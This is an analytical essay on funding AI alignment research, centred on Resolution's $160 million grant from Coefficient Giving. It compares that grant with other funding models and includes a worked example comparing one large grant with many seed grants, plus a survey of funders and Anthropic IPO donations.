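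The hardware project probably had the same advantage. A new language model doesn't add a security feature to an existing chip, and AI companies have little reason to pay for something that lets outsiders limit what they do. On those grounds it was a better candidate for several years of committed money than the machine-learning organization. Its main risk was instead that a working design would achieve little unless chip makers adopted it or governments required them to, and an FRO's budget can't secure either. Ammann's plan includes hardware security among the applications ARIA might support, but ARIA's open cybersecurity call asks for software components, so the team would have to find money for a prototype elsewhere.

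## Resolution: a $160 million grant for a portfolio of alignment research

Coefficient Giving took six weeks to approve a $160 million grant to Resolution, a Berkeley non-profit founded in June 2026 by researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus. The grant is nearly seven times as large as the one ARIA cancelled. It is the largest test so far of block funding in alignment, and it lets Resolution's leaders divide the money among several lines of research and drop any that fail.

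Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at UK AISI and earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for leaving and also wrote that progress on technical safety was too slow. Daniel Murfet, Timaeus's head of research, had already given up a tenured post in mathematics. They launched the organization as Sequent but renamed it two weeks later because a month-old start-up run by a friend of Irving's had the same name, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

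### Two-thirds of the money is guaranteed

Resolution announced the grant on 9 July. Its base funding is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". About two-thirds of the total is guaranteed, compared with about 1% of the maximum award for an NSF X-Lab team.

Both conditions concern the resources Resolution uses, not its discoveries. Resolution does not forfeit the $52 million if a theory fails in the first year, so its researchers can take scientific risks without endangering their jobs, consistent with Manso's theory. But it could lose money by hiring slowly. The incentive to hire quickly is worrying because Redwood's chief executive called growing too fast that organization's most important error. The condition on computing is easier to defend, since nobody in July 2026 could forecast how much computing automated research would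 need in 2028. Neither side has published the hiring target or its deadline.

The length of the grant isn't public either. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It calls Resolution's grant the funder's largest ever for AI safety but gives no term for it. Anyone who leaves a permanent job to join Resolution has reason to ask, because the length determines whether $108 million is a generous budget or a tight one.

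The base also includes a small budget for regranting to outside alignment researchers and to shared infrastructure that the field depends on. The size of this budget is also unpublished. At 5% of the base (a guess), it would be $5.4 million, enough for three or four one-year grants to teams like the hypothetical team of six. Some of Resolution's founders have experience choosing small projects from running the Alignment Project at UK AISI, but they would be judging groups that compete with Resolution for staff.

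Coefficient Giving could move quickly partly because a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It had also funded Timaeus since early 2025, so it already knew half of Resolution's founding team. Like Redwood in 2021, Resolution received millions of dollars as a new organization, but its leaders had already run research teams.

### What the researchers hope to prove

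AI companies mostly look for bad behaviour in their models and train it away. *Sequent scale and automation*, Resolution's launch announcement, argues that this approach gives no principled way to tell when the methods will stop working. The founders want reasons to expect that models that behave well in training and testing will also behave well on long real-world tasks, where people cannot check every step.

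One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably small with enough training and data. Researchers have proved results like this for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under assumptions about training, then make real training match the assumptions as closely as it can. The founders accept that the match won't be exact. A theorem whose assumptions hold only approximately guarantees nothing by itself, so researchers would have to find out by experiment how far the real system departs from it.

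Debate is a good example. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker system picks the winner. The hope is that when both argue as well as possible, the honest side wins, because a lie is easier to expose than to defend. Irving has worked on the theory of this method. Even if that hope is justified, training might never produce debaters that argue that well. Two mediocre debaters could settle into a pattern where the more confident one wins, and the theory would not apply to them.

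### Why the founders wanted one large organization

Timaeus's research could help with that gap. Singular learning theory describes how a network's structure changes during training, so it might show whether debaters can reach the honest outcome and when developers should intervene to steer them there. Debate might supply the behaviour to aim for, which the theory doesn't specify. The founders argue that each line of work doesn't have to succeed as completely if another can fill its gaps, and that this is more likely when the researchers talk constantly. If superintelligence is three years away, groups in separate organizations that compare ideas every six months would have about six exchanges before it arrives, while people in one building could have that many in a week.

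The second part of their case is computing, since Resolution wants AI systems to do much of the research. Most of this is ordinary engineering, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check another's work. Theory should make the research more reliable by adding a second filter against false progress. In an invented example, AI agents produce 1,000 research ideas, of which ten are right. If experiments pass every right idea and one in ten of the wrong ones, ten right ideas and 99 wrong ones remain. If researchers also require a sketch of a proof, and that filter is equally strict but makes different mistakes, only about ten wrong ideas remain. People can examine the remaining twenty ideas carefully, but would struggle with more than a hundred.

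Generating and testing all those ideas costs more than small groups can afford. Resolution says it will spend money on AI models and on small and medium experiments but won't do large training runs. It therefore avoids the most expensive part of LawZero's plan, which depends on training a single new kind of model.

As evidence that AI can now contribute to theory, the founders point to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry conjecture that AI had recently disproved. But that problem was clearly stated, while alignment has few agreed definitions, and the founders think choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They say they are not confident automation will work in time, and they cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, on mistakes that are hard to catch. If both filters miss the same kind of error, having more agents would only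 produce wrong conclusions faster.

Larger organizations can also spread security costs over more staff. The founders expect AI companies to keep some of their best models from the public for long periods and to share them only with organizations that can protect them. If this takes a security team of six, each costing $440,000 a year, the team would add 75% to the payroll of a group of eight researchers, but less than 8% to that of an organization of 80.

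Finally, a big organization lets funders give a large sum through one grant. Many donors want to give to AI safety, but few people can evaluate the proposals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving from May 2026, describes dozens of philanthropists with tens of billions of dollars to give and very few advisers to guide them. Coefficient Giving also names staff time as the main limit on its impact. A single $160 million grant therefore suits the funder, whether or not it is the best thing for the field. This reason is weaker than the other three because donors could also solve the problem by hiring more grantmakers.

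### Research directors and a changing portfolio

Resolution tries to keep the advantages of small teams by dividing itself into research areas. A handful of research directors have substantial autonomy over research direction, hiring and team culture, and all of them report to Irving. The founders' list of possible areas includes:

- ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, including debate;
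- theories of how networks learn;
- heuristic arguments, which try to explain what a model knows and estimate the odds of rare failures;
- game theory;
- the "personas", or characters, that models adopt.

The published description doesn't include separate budgets for directors. A director who chooses the research but must ask Irving for money has less independence than the head of a small non-profit. If Irving and a director disagree about a failing project, Irving could end it by moving its computing to other work. This may often be the right decision, and block funding allows it. But a would-be founder who joins Resolution would depend on a boss, rather than a funder, to let the work continue.

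The founders left AI companies out of their plans partly because they think safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches. They expect the same pressure inside Resolution, and intend to resist it by making a varied portfolio part of the culture and supporting outside groups. A shared building also exposes every project to the same mistakes. Suppose, again with invented odds, that five projects each have a 10% chance of success. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. Now suppose there is an even chance that one common problem, such as faulty AI-assisted research, ruins all five. To keep its overall 10% chance, each project would need a 20% chance when the problem doesn't occur, and the chance of at least one success would fall to 34%. The loss is modest, so the founders' plan could still come out ahead if frequent conversation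 raises each project's chances enough.

This structure makes Resolution a block-funded institute rather than an FRO. It has no single product to finish, and its founders say the portfolio will depend on which directors join. By September it was also hiring for a philosophy team, which was not on its launch list. It plans to keep growing and has no closing date or plan to hand over its work. Its closest equivalent to an FRO's product is the software it builds for automated research, which it hopes to share with similar organizations where security allows.

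An FRO's board can judge its success by whether the tool works. Resolution's success is harder for its funder to judge, because it promises either progress towards safe AI or evidence of why alignment is difficult. Both would be valuable, but a weak programme could also report that the problem was hard. Resolution could make its negative results more persuasive by stating in advance what each project would have to show, and by asking outsiders to look for approaches that its researchers had missed.

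### Money per person

The founders aimed for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after the launch. At that size, the whole grant comes to $2–4 million per person, but the annual figure depends on how quickly Resolution hires and how long the money has to last. The estimates below assume that it started with 15 people, grows steadily to its target over two years, and then stays the same size. Resolution hasn't published its starting headcount or the grant's term, so both are guesses.

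| If the money lasts | Base only, 40 staff | Base only, 80 staff | Full grant, 40 staff | Full grant, 80 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $2.0 million | $1.1 million | $2.9 million | $1.7 million |
| Three years | $1.1 million | $620,000 | $1.7 million | $910,000 |
| Four years | $800,000 | $420,000 | $1.2 million | $630,000 |

Each figure is the amount available per person per year for all costs, including computing, security, offices and regranting. A typical FRO budgets about $350,000, which would barely cover one experienced researcher's salary at Resolution. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September, lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000, and the second-lowest of its five levels pays $346,000. Low pay, which Timaeus's founders used to complain about, is no longer a problem, since even the lowest salary is about twice what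 Timaeus spent per person on all its costs in its first fourteen months.

If the average salary is $350,000, and benefits, payroll taxes and office space add a quarter, each person costs about $440,000 a year. At that rate, the base would not quite cover 80 people for four years, even with nothing spent on computing. If Resolution spends as much on computing and other expenses as on staff, the base would last a little over two years with a staff target of 80, or nearly four with a target of 40. The conditional money would extend those periods to about three and five years.

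Resolution may be growing faster than this. A July listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* describes it as "scaling to 60+ staff in six months", though the board warns that AI wrote its summaries. On the same assumptions, sixty people would use up the base in about two years, which is similar to the length of Redwood's new term. Hiring quickly would help Resolution meet its condition for the extra money, but it would also make Resolution need that money sooner.

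### Founders and junior researchers

The founders raise two of the objections themselves. Experienced people who can start research organizations are scarce, and the founders admit that Resolution may add to the shortage by recruiting them. Its first staff came from two groups that were already doing alignment research, so it had added nobody to the field when it opened. Smaller groups can't easily compete on pay. With benefits and overheads, a researcher at Resolution's lowest advertised salary would cost about $295,000, more than the hypothetical team of six can spend on any one person.

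One reply is that people who would make good research leaders don't necessarily want to raise money or run payroll, and Resolution gives them a team without requiring them to do either. Resolution also says that its pay, though high for a non-profit, won't match the shares that AI companies offer, so some of its recruits might otherwise have joined those companies. Figures on where its recruits came from would largely settle the question, but nobody has published any.

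New groups are still forming. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence to develop formal definitions of safety and mechanisms that meet them, according to RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence*. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. These two institutes show that theorists with strong reputations can still get started elsewhere, though Resolution may have discouraged others.

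The objection about junior researchers is stronger. Resolution does not plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and its founders accept that this may reduce opportunities for junior researchers. They also think healthy fields get many of their new ideas from contact between generations. If the most experienced alignment researchers move to an organization that doesn't train newcomers, small groups and universities lose mentors as well as colleagues.

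The founders' answer is to work with organizations that train people, and they have asked for ideas about postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. Some staff also mentor through MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety. In MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a co-founder offers to supervise projects on headhunting, large prizes for useful research, and the operations of a growing research team. This mentoring could ease the shortage of founders, but it doesn't replace a first research job. Resolution could fund a few places each year for early-career researchers at little cost. Ten places at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million, about 2% of the base.

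### One funder

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Funding Anthropalypse, 2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, suggests testing this kind of dependence by asking whether anyone else could become the main funder if the current one left. He estimates that Coefficient Giving almost always gives at least ten times as much as any other funder in AI safety. It expects to commit more than $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, so if Lewars is right, the next largest funder gives around $100 million at most. An 80-person Resolution that spent as much on computing as on staff would need $70 million a year, most of what that funder gives, so it would fail the test.

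Dependence on a funder can change decisions well before the money stops. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Resolution's researchers are less exposed to this pressure than most while the base funding lasts. But a director planning a five-year theory programme may start asking that question around the second year, especially if the funder has become enthusiastic about something else.

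Lewars wants several large funders but raises serious objections himself. New funders would be less skilled at first and might poach experienced grantmakers. With many independent funders, a harmful project could also get funded if only the most optimistic one supported it. Lewars answers that a handful of funders who share information can avoid most of these problems. He runs an advisory business and a fund of his own, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. None of these objections is a reason for Resolution to keep depending on one donor, since a second could support it without creating a new foundation.

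Resolution intends to find other funders once it has shown that AI-assisted alignment research works. At launch it planned to raise $100–150 million, which it exceeded, and then at least ten times as much. That second round would be $1 billion or more, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year to all its technical AI safety, security and field-building work. Resolution would therefore have to attract other funders or accept being much smaller than planned. The renewal decision has no published date.

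Resolution hopes the new money will come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich through Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). But Resolution stayed out of the AI companies partly because it "might need to yell" if it found only obstacles to alignment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised this independence in *Import AI 461* (2026), writing that organizations like Sequent can raise the alarm if they think the leading companies are doing something dangerous. Resolution would find that harder while asking those companies' shareholders for a billion dollars. Coefficient Giving's money is less of a problem in this respect, and Resolution could protect itself by keeping enough of it in reserve to survive a refusal. Six months' pay for 60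 people would cost about $13 million, or 12% of the base.

### Whether the money could have seeded many teams

The $108 million base would pay for 72 one-year grants to the hypothetical team of six. The objection is that Resolution's founders, however good, can't think of as many approaches as 72 separate teams could, and that a large grant relies too much on Irving's judgement. Lewars adds that one funder is rarely suited to assess both $100 million grants and $100,000 seed grants, because the two need different timetables, checks and tolerance for risk.

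But Coefficient Giving probably didn't have to choose between them. In August alone it committed $352 million to its AI safety work, more than twice the Resolution grant. In September it launched a call for new founders, which its *Project Tailwind* (2026) describes as a search for "ambitious AI safety initiatives". The field seems to be short of capable founders and people to assess them, so cancelling Resolution's grant would not have created 72 good teams. The objection would be much stronger if money became scarce again, because Coefficient Giving might then cut small grants first to sustain a large institute whose staff had left other jobs to join it.

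The press was more interested in the size of the gift. Pirate Wires (2026) estimated it at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI began as a non-profit. OpenAI has since become one of the companies Resolution is trying to keep up with. That change may be more useful than the size comparison to anyone deciding how firmly to write a non-profit's purpose into its rules.

### Hires and results by December

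Six months after launch, Resolution's visible progress is mostly in recruitment. It has advertised for researchers, engineers, operations staff and security engineers. MATS's *David Demitri Africa* describes Africa as a research scientist at Resolution who studies the character and motivations of AI systems. The new philosophy team is meant to examine what developers should mean by concepts such as honesty, which moral theories should guide a model's behaviour, and how much conceptual work people should delegate to AI. This covers part of what one reader of the launch announcement, who thought the agenda "genuinely promising", had urged the founders to study: what goals a strong AI should have.

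Resolution's total number of staff is uncertain. In November, Simplify's *Resolution*, a page on a jobs site, listed 11 to 50 employees and five open positions. The page is poor evidence because it gets the history of the organization's name wrong, but nothing on it suggests that Resolution had already reached 60 staff.

It's too early to credit the grant with research results. Two papers from the autumn, *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) and *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), draw on work by Murfet and colleagues, much of which predates the grant. They are better evidence of what Timaeus started on small grants than of what $108 million can achieve. The first fair test of the larger sum will be whether Resolution's teams produce something that neither UK AISI's researchers nor Timaeus could have produced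 alone, such as a debate method with a demonstration that training reaches the honest outcome in a small model.

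## One long grant or many small ones: what the cases share and a worked comparison

Resolution's grant is unusually large, but most of the groups below were as free as Resolution is to change their own goals.

| Case | Money | Length | Scope | Who could change the goal | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators | More than a typical NIH grant | Five years, usually renewed once | One scientist's research | The scientist | More top-cited papers than similar scientists |
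| Lean FRO | Just under $30 million (an estimate) | Five years from 2023 | One language and its tools | The FRO, through its roadmaps | AI companies rely on Lean; the FRO must become a foundation by August 2028 |
| Forest Neurotech | $14 million from one donor, plus others | Not published | A brain-imaging device and shared tools | The team and its board | Device in an early trial; founders started two companies |
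| Artemis | $35 million sought, apparently never raised | None | Better animal models | The founder | Closed in December 2025 |
| Arena BioWorks | $500 million announced | Not published | Disease research and new drug companies | Its leaders and investors | Investors closed it in 2025 |
| FTX Future Fund's AI grantees | About $30 million, apart from Anthropic | Varied | Many projects | Mostly the grantees | Fund collapsed in 2022, leaving promises unpaid |
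| Timaeus | $142,000, later $1.6 million | Six months at first | One theory of how networks learn | The team | Merged into Resolution |
| Redwood Research | Over $20 million, later $36.6 million | 18 months for the largest early grant | General support | Its leaders | Early layoffs; later investigated a breach for OpenAI |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million | Three years from 2025 | Several lines of safety research | Its leaders | Growing |
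| Coordinal | $125,000 | Six months' costs at most | One software product | The founders | Closed in early 2026 |
| LawZero | $30 million, then up to C$300 million | 18 months at first | One approach to safe AI | Its leaders | Theory published; main system at an early stage |
| ARIA's machine-learning organization | £18 million | Two years | AI for four technical jobs | The winner and ARIA together | Cancelled before award |
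| Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Not published | A portfolio | Its leader and research directors | Hiring; too early for results |

### What the cases have in common

Arena's staff, the FTX grantees and the teams that applied to ARIA all lost money they had hoped for or counted on, but not because of poor work. Arena's investors blamed the market, FTX's founder had committed fraud, and ARIA decided that AI companies would soon do the work anyway. Milestones and annual reviews protect a funder against weak teams, so they would not have prevented these losses. A longer commitment would not have helped the teams much either, unless they had already received the money.

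The groups that could change their plans generally did. The Lean FRO, Redwood and Timaeus all dropped or rewrote projects within about two years, and none had to renegotiate a grant first. ARIA's organization would have had to agree its milestones with ARIA, which cancelled it when the goal looked out of date. One cancellation is weak evidence, and no alignment group in the table has yet worked for three or more guaranteed years towards a goal it couldn't change, so the strictest version of an FRO is still untested in this field.

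In alignment, the big grants have mostly gone to people whose work the funder already knew. FAR.AI had three years of research and events behind it, and Resolution's founders had run teams elsewhere. Redwood's first millions are the main exception. The field already does something like giving seed grants and then backing the best groups, but different funders often pay for the two stages. Timaeus's first donors paid for a test, and Open Philanthropy used the result. A single funder with a fixed budget has to pay for both the test and the follow-up from the same money.

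The table can't show how often small grants succeed. A group that fails after one small grant usually leaves no public record, and Coordinal's case is known only because its founder wrote a postmortem. Comparing the two approaches therefore means guessing at the odds of success.

### Spending $12 million in two ways

This example is illustrative, and all its odds are guesses. A funder has $12 million for one alignment problem. Under Plan A, it gives one team $3 million a year for four years, enough for twelve people at $250,000 each. Under Plan B, it gives sixteen teams $250,000 each for a year, enough for one person per team. The funder then gives the best team the remaining $8 million, enough for ten or eleven people for three more years.

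Suppose that only a "good" team can solve the problem, and that one team in ten is good. The chance that all of Plan B's sixteen teams are bad is 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or 18.5%, so at least one is good 81.5% of the time. The funder studies Plan A's team more carefully before choosing it, so that team has a 30% chance of being good. A good team succeeds 60% of the time with Plan A's four years and 40% of the time with Plan B's shorter, smaller follow-up.

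Plan A then succeeds 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of the time. Plan B's chance of success is 0.815 × 0.40 × *q*, where *q* is how often the funder picks a good team after the seed year when there is one to pick. With perfect judgement, Plan B would succeed about 33% of the time. It beats Plan A only if *q* is above about 55%. If the funder chose at random, Plan B would succeed 12% of the time, so the funder has to learn a great deal from the seed year for Plan B to be the better choice.

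Plan B leaves out the funder's 30% favourite. If the funder includes it along with fifteen ordinary teams, the chance of having at least one good team rises to about 86%, and the break-even point falls only slightly, to 53%. Most of Plan B's advantage comes from the number of teams.

A seed year may not tell the funder enough to reach 55%. Suppose 70% of good teams and 10% of weak teams produce something impressive in that year. On average, the sixteen teams include 1.6 good ones and 14.4 weak ones, so the funder sees impressive work from about 1.1 good teams and 1.4 weak ones. If it can't tell these apart, it picks a good team 41% of the time. Plan B then succeeds in 16.5% of cases, slightly less often than Plan A.

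If only 5% of weak teams impress the funder, Plan B's chance rises to 21%. The break-even rate for weak teams is about 8%. That leaves little room for error, especially since teams that need more money have every reason to present their results well. Good teams also have to impress the funder. If only half of them do so in the seed year, Plan B's chance falls back to 17%, even with the 5% rate for weak teams. One person working for a year may well not have enough to show.

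### Which numbers matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time to show roughly how fragile the 55% is. Each cell gives the new assumption, followed by how often the funder would have to pick a good team for Plan B to match Plan A.

| Assumption, with its original value | Change that hurts Plan B | Change that helps Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A's team is good (30%) | 40%: needs 74% | 20%: needs 37% |
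| Each seeded team is good (10%) | 5%: needs 80% | 20%: needs 46% |
| A good team succeeds with the follow-up (40%) | 30%: needs 74% | 50%: needs 44% |
| A good team succeeds with four years (60%) | 70%: needs 64% | 50%: needs 46% |
| Number of teams sharing the $4 million (16) | 8: needs 79% | 32: needs 47% |

The funder's confidence in its favourite matters a lot, and it is also the number the funder can most easily investigate before spending anything. If the favourite has more than about a 61% chance of being good, Plan A is better even when Plan B includes the same team and the seed year's results are never misleading. A group with a long record is more likely to reach that threshold than new founders are.

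The proportion of good teams matters much more when they are scarce. If only one in twenty is good, the sixteen seeds often include none, and Plan B needs excellent judgement to catch up. Doubling the original one in ten helps Plan B less than halving it hurts, because at one in ten the sixteen seeds already include a good team most of the time.

Spreading the seed money over 32 teams would give each $125,000, as much as Coordinal raised from its investors. The apparent benefit assumes that the follow-up odds and the funder's judgement stay fixed, as in the table, but both would probably get worse if no team had enough money to test its idea. Giving eight teams $500,000 each would reveal more in the seed year, but the funder would have to pick correctly 79% of the time. Eight larger seeds may still be the better choice for work that needs engineers and a lot of computing.

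Plan B also has benefits that the success rates leave out. Almost half the time, the sixteen include two or more good teams, and another funder could support one that this funder passes over. The funder can also keep its $8 million if no team impresses it. If Plan A fails, the field still learns more about one approach, but all the money has been spent.

However, sixteen teams take longer to assess than one. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. That is at least $17–33 million per person. If assessing Plan A's team takes a month, and Plan B takes a week per team plus a month to compare them at the end, Plan B uses about sixteen more weeks of a grantmaker's time, in which an average grantmaker would otherwise direct $5–10 million. For a funder short of staff,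 the time Plan B takes can therefore matter nearly as much as the money it costs.

This shortage is already changing how the largest funder works. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals as it came to expect advanced AI sooner, and moved staff to searching for people to fill particular gaps. That search takes far more staff time per dollar than reading applications, but it also gives the funder a better-informed favourite, the factor that most helps Plan A.

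### The odds of surviving four years

Plan A has an 18% chance of success only if the team is sure of funding for all four years. On annual grants, the team would need three renewals. If each has an 85% chance, the team has a 61% chance of getting all three (0.85<sup>3</sup>). If the funder renews good and weak teams equally often, Plan A's chance of success drops from 18% to 11%.

Renewals look better when the funder can tell good teams from weak ones. Suppose it renews good teams 95% of the time and weak ones 60% of the time. After three renewals, 86% of the good teams are still running, but only 22% of the weak ones are. Plan A's success rate falls to about 15%, but the funder spends about $8 million on average instead of $12 million, so it gets more success per dollar.

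Manso's model predicts that researchers who fear losing their jobs will avoid risky methods, which could offset that saving. In this example, the saving disappears if insecurity cuts a good team's chance of success from 60% to about 46%. Nobody has measured the effect in alignment groups, and the grant-length studies are little help because most of the people in them already had university jobs.

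AI progress can also end a project's usefulness while the team is still being paid. If there is a 25% chance each year that better AI makes the goal pointless, the chance that it still matters after four years is 32% (0.75<sup>4</sup>). The 25% is a guess. ARIA's goal lasted about 15 months from its first request for interested teams to the cancellation, but that is only one case.

This risk helps Plan B only if it affects each team's goal separately. The funder can then drop any team whose goal has become pointless by the end of the seed year, which lowers the break-even point from 55% to 47%. The chosen team's goal could still become pointless during the next three years. If the same AI advance would make every team's goal pointless, it hurts both plans equally and the break-even point stays at 55%.

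Letting the team change its goal helps much more. Suppose a team whose goal becomes pointless can find a useful new one half the time. The yearly risk of being left without a useful goal is then 12.5%, and the chance of still doing useful work after four years rises from 32% to 59%. That nearly doubles the value of either plan without extra funding, though the funder gives up some control. Changing goals may be difficult, as it would have been for ARIA's machine-learning organization.

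### What short forecasts for advanced AI imply

The same progress in AI led ARIA to stop its largest award and Resolution's founders to conclude that it was time to raise more money than ever. The decisions are compatible because ARIA was going to pay for something that AI companies were already building, while Resolution plans to use what they build.

If advanced AI arrives within a few years, a staged process uses up a large part of the time that is left. In the $12 million example, Plan A's team has done 24 person-years of work by the end of year two. Plan B's chosen team has done about 12, assuming the funder chooses without delay. By the end of year four the gap is proportionally smaller, at 48 person-years against 33. A funder who expects the important decisions about AI in two or three years should count the seed year as a large loss of time. It also has less reason to hold money back,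 since the $8 million won't help if it arrives too late.

Resolution makes a related argument in announcing its grant. It says alignment groups have to work at a similar pace to AI companies, which have more resources and learn faster from their experiments. That is a reason to give a team enough money to move quickly, but it doesn't determine how long the grant should last. A funder could give Resolution the same sum over two years instead of four, and probably should if it expects advanced AI soon.

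The same forecasts make any plan for year four less reliable. A funder who promises four years of money for a fixed method is betting that the method will still apply to AI systems that don't exist yet. This is why Dalrymple moved ARIA's programme towards software, where he thought feedback was much faster than in physical systems and the programme could have an effect sooner. According to the programme's page, ARIA now accepts cybersecurity proposals at any time and reviews them in quarterly batches, so a team with a new idea doesn't have to wait for next year's competition.

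Forecasts of advanced AI are also quite uncertain, so a grant may turn out to be too long or too short, and too short is worse. A team that gets four years of money but needs only two can return the rest or spend it on something else, while a team that gets one year but needs four may lose its staff. This favours longer funding where the team is free to change its work. A longer grant doesn't help much if the contract names a product, because the third and fourth years may pay for something nobody wants.

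### Where the money will come from

AI safety has more funding than ever. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. These are best guesses from public information, and they count some money twice because funders give to each other. The largest estimates are below.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
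|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving will give about three times as much as the next funder in 2026, well short of the tenfold lead Jack Lewars described, although Longview mainly advises other donors and controls only some of the money itself. Including the smaller funders, the total is about $16 million per staff member, close to the bottom of the range from Hazell's estimates.

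Staffing helps explain why funders make such large grants. Coefficient Giving's 226 listed grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. Two people at the OpenAI Foundation could not assess dozens of new teams a year and also give away $250 million, so they will probably favour big grants to established groups. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with one staff member because it lets individual donors decide, but those grants averaged about $26,000. Sixteen seed grants of $250,000 each fall between these two approaches. This is some evidence that seed money of this size is harder to find than the total suggests, though Coefficient Giving's average can include many small grants.

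Coefficient Giving looks like a dependable source of renewals for the next few years. It is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) sets out plans to prepare for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028, and describes its main donors as eager to give faster. A group that Coefficient Giving likes may therefore have a better than 85% chance at each renewal. At 95%, the chance of surviving three renewals is 86%, so a guaranteed four years is worth less to the group.

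The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has more money but wider interests. In March 2026 OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes alignment. The foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* calls the technical alignment problem critical but "only one part of the puzzle", alongside such things as public infrastructure and industry coordination. An alignment group applying there will compete with projects on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

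### Anthropic's shares and the timing of gifts

The largest possible source is Anthropic stock. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November, into its own Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for giving the money away. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, and the company will add roughly $53 billion in matching shares. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, about $112 billion at the offer price. The co-founders can revoke their pledges, which are not included in the total for the first two channels.

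Not much of this money can reach an alignment group yet. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, unless the company's results allow earlier sales. The co-founders may have to wait until November 2027. Shares that employees put into donor-advised funds, which hold charitable money until the donor chooses a recipient, may take longer still because nothing requires a payout. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes poverty and animal welfare charities that hope for a share.

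The value of these gifts depends on the share price. The first two channels were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, and $144 billion at the price on 23 November. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the $83 offer price, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which would make the two channels worth nearly $200 billion. Their value rose by more than a third in eleven days, and it could fall as quickly. Pollard reports doubts about how much will be available, citing high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at Nvidia.

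A crash would hit several AI safety funders at once. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, and new donors from Anthropic hold Anthropic shares. The forecast of at least $37 billion a year in new giving assumes that donors spend a tenth of about $370 billion in assets each year, so if the assets halve, so does the giving. An alignment group with three such donors would be as exposed as Arena was.

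In the $12 million example, a crash in AI shares mainly threatens the $8 million that Plan B holds back. If there is a 20% chance that a crash wipes out the follow-up money, the seed year has to identify a good team 69% of the time instead of 55%. Plan A avoids this risk only if the team receives all $12 million at the start. If the funder pays $3 million a year out of AI shares, three-quarters of the grant is exposed to the same crash. Either plan is safe from a crash if the funder sells the shares first and keeps the money in cash.

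Expected growth in funding is an argument for small grants now. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the reasoning of Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. If much more money will reach a cause next year, a dollar given this year is worth more because it can prepare groups to use that money. A one-year seed grant that starts in January 2027 would end in January 2028, after both of Anthropic's selling restrictions have ended. If the shares hold their value, a group with good first results could then seek follow-up money at an unusually good time, and the original funder could spend more of its $12 million on seed grants.

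The weak point in this plan is again the shortage of people who can judge the results. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach projects because grantmakers are so few. Coefficient Giving, which is hiring grantmakers, is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" what would happen, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. A seed team whose money runs out in January 2028 could still wait six months for a decision, even with billions of dollars available.

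A funder can cover that gap cheaply by promising extra months of pay in advance, as it can when a renewal is late. Each seed team has one person, so six months of pay costs $125,000 per team. Promising this to the best four of the sixteen teams would cost $500,000, a sixteenth of the follow-up money.
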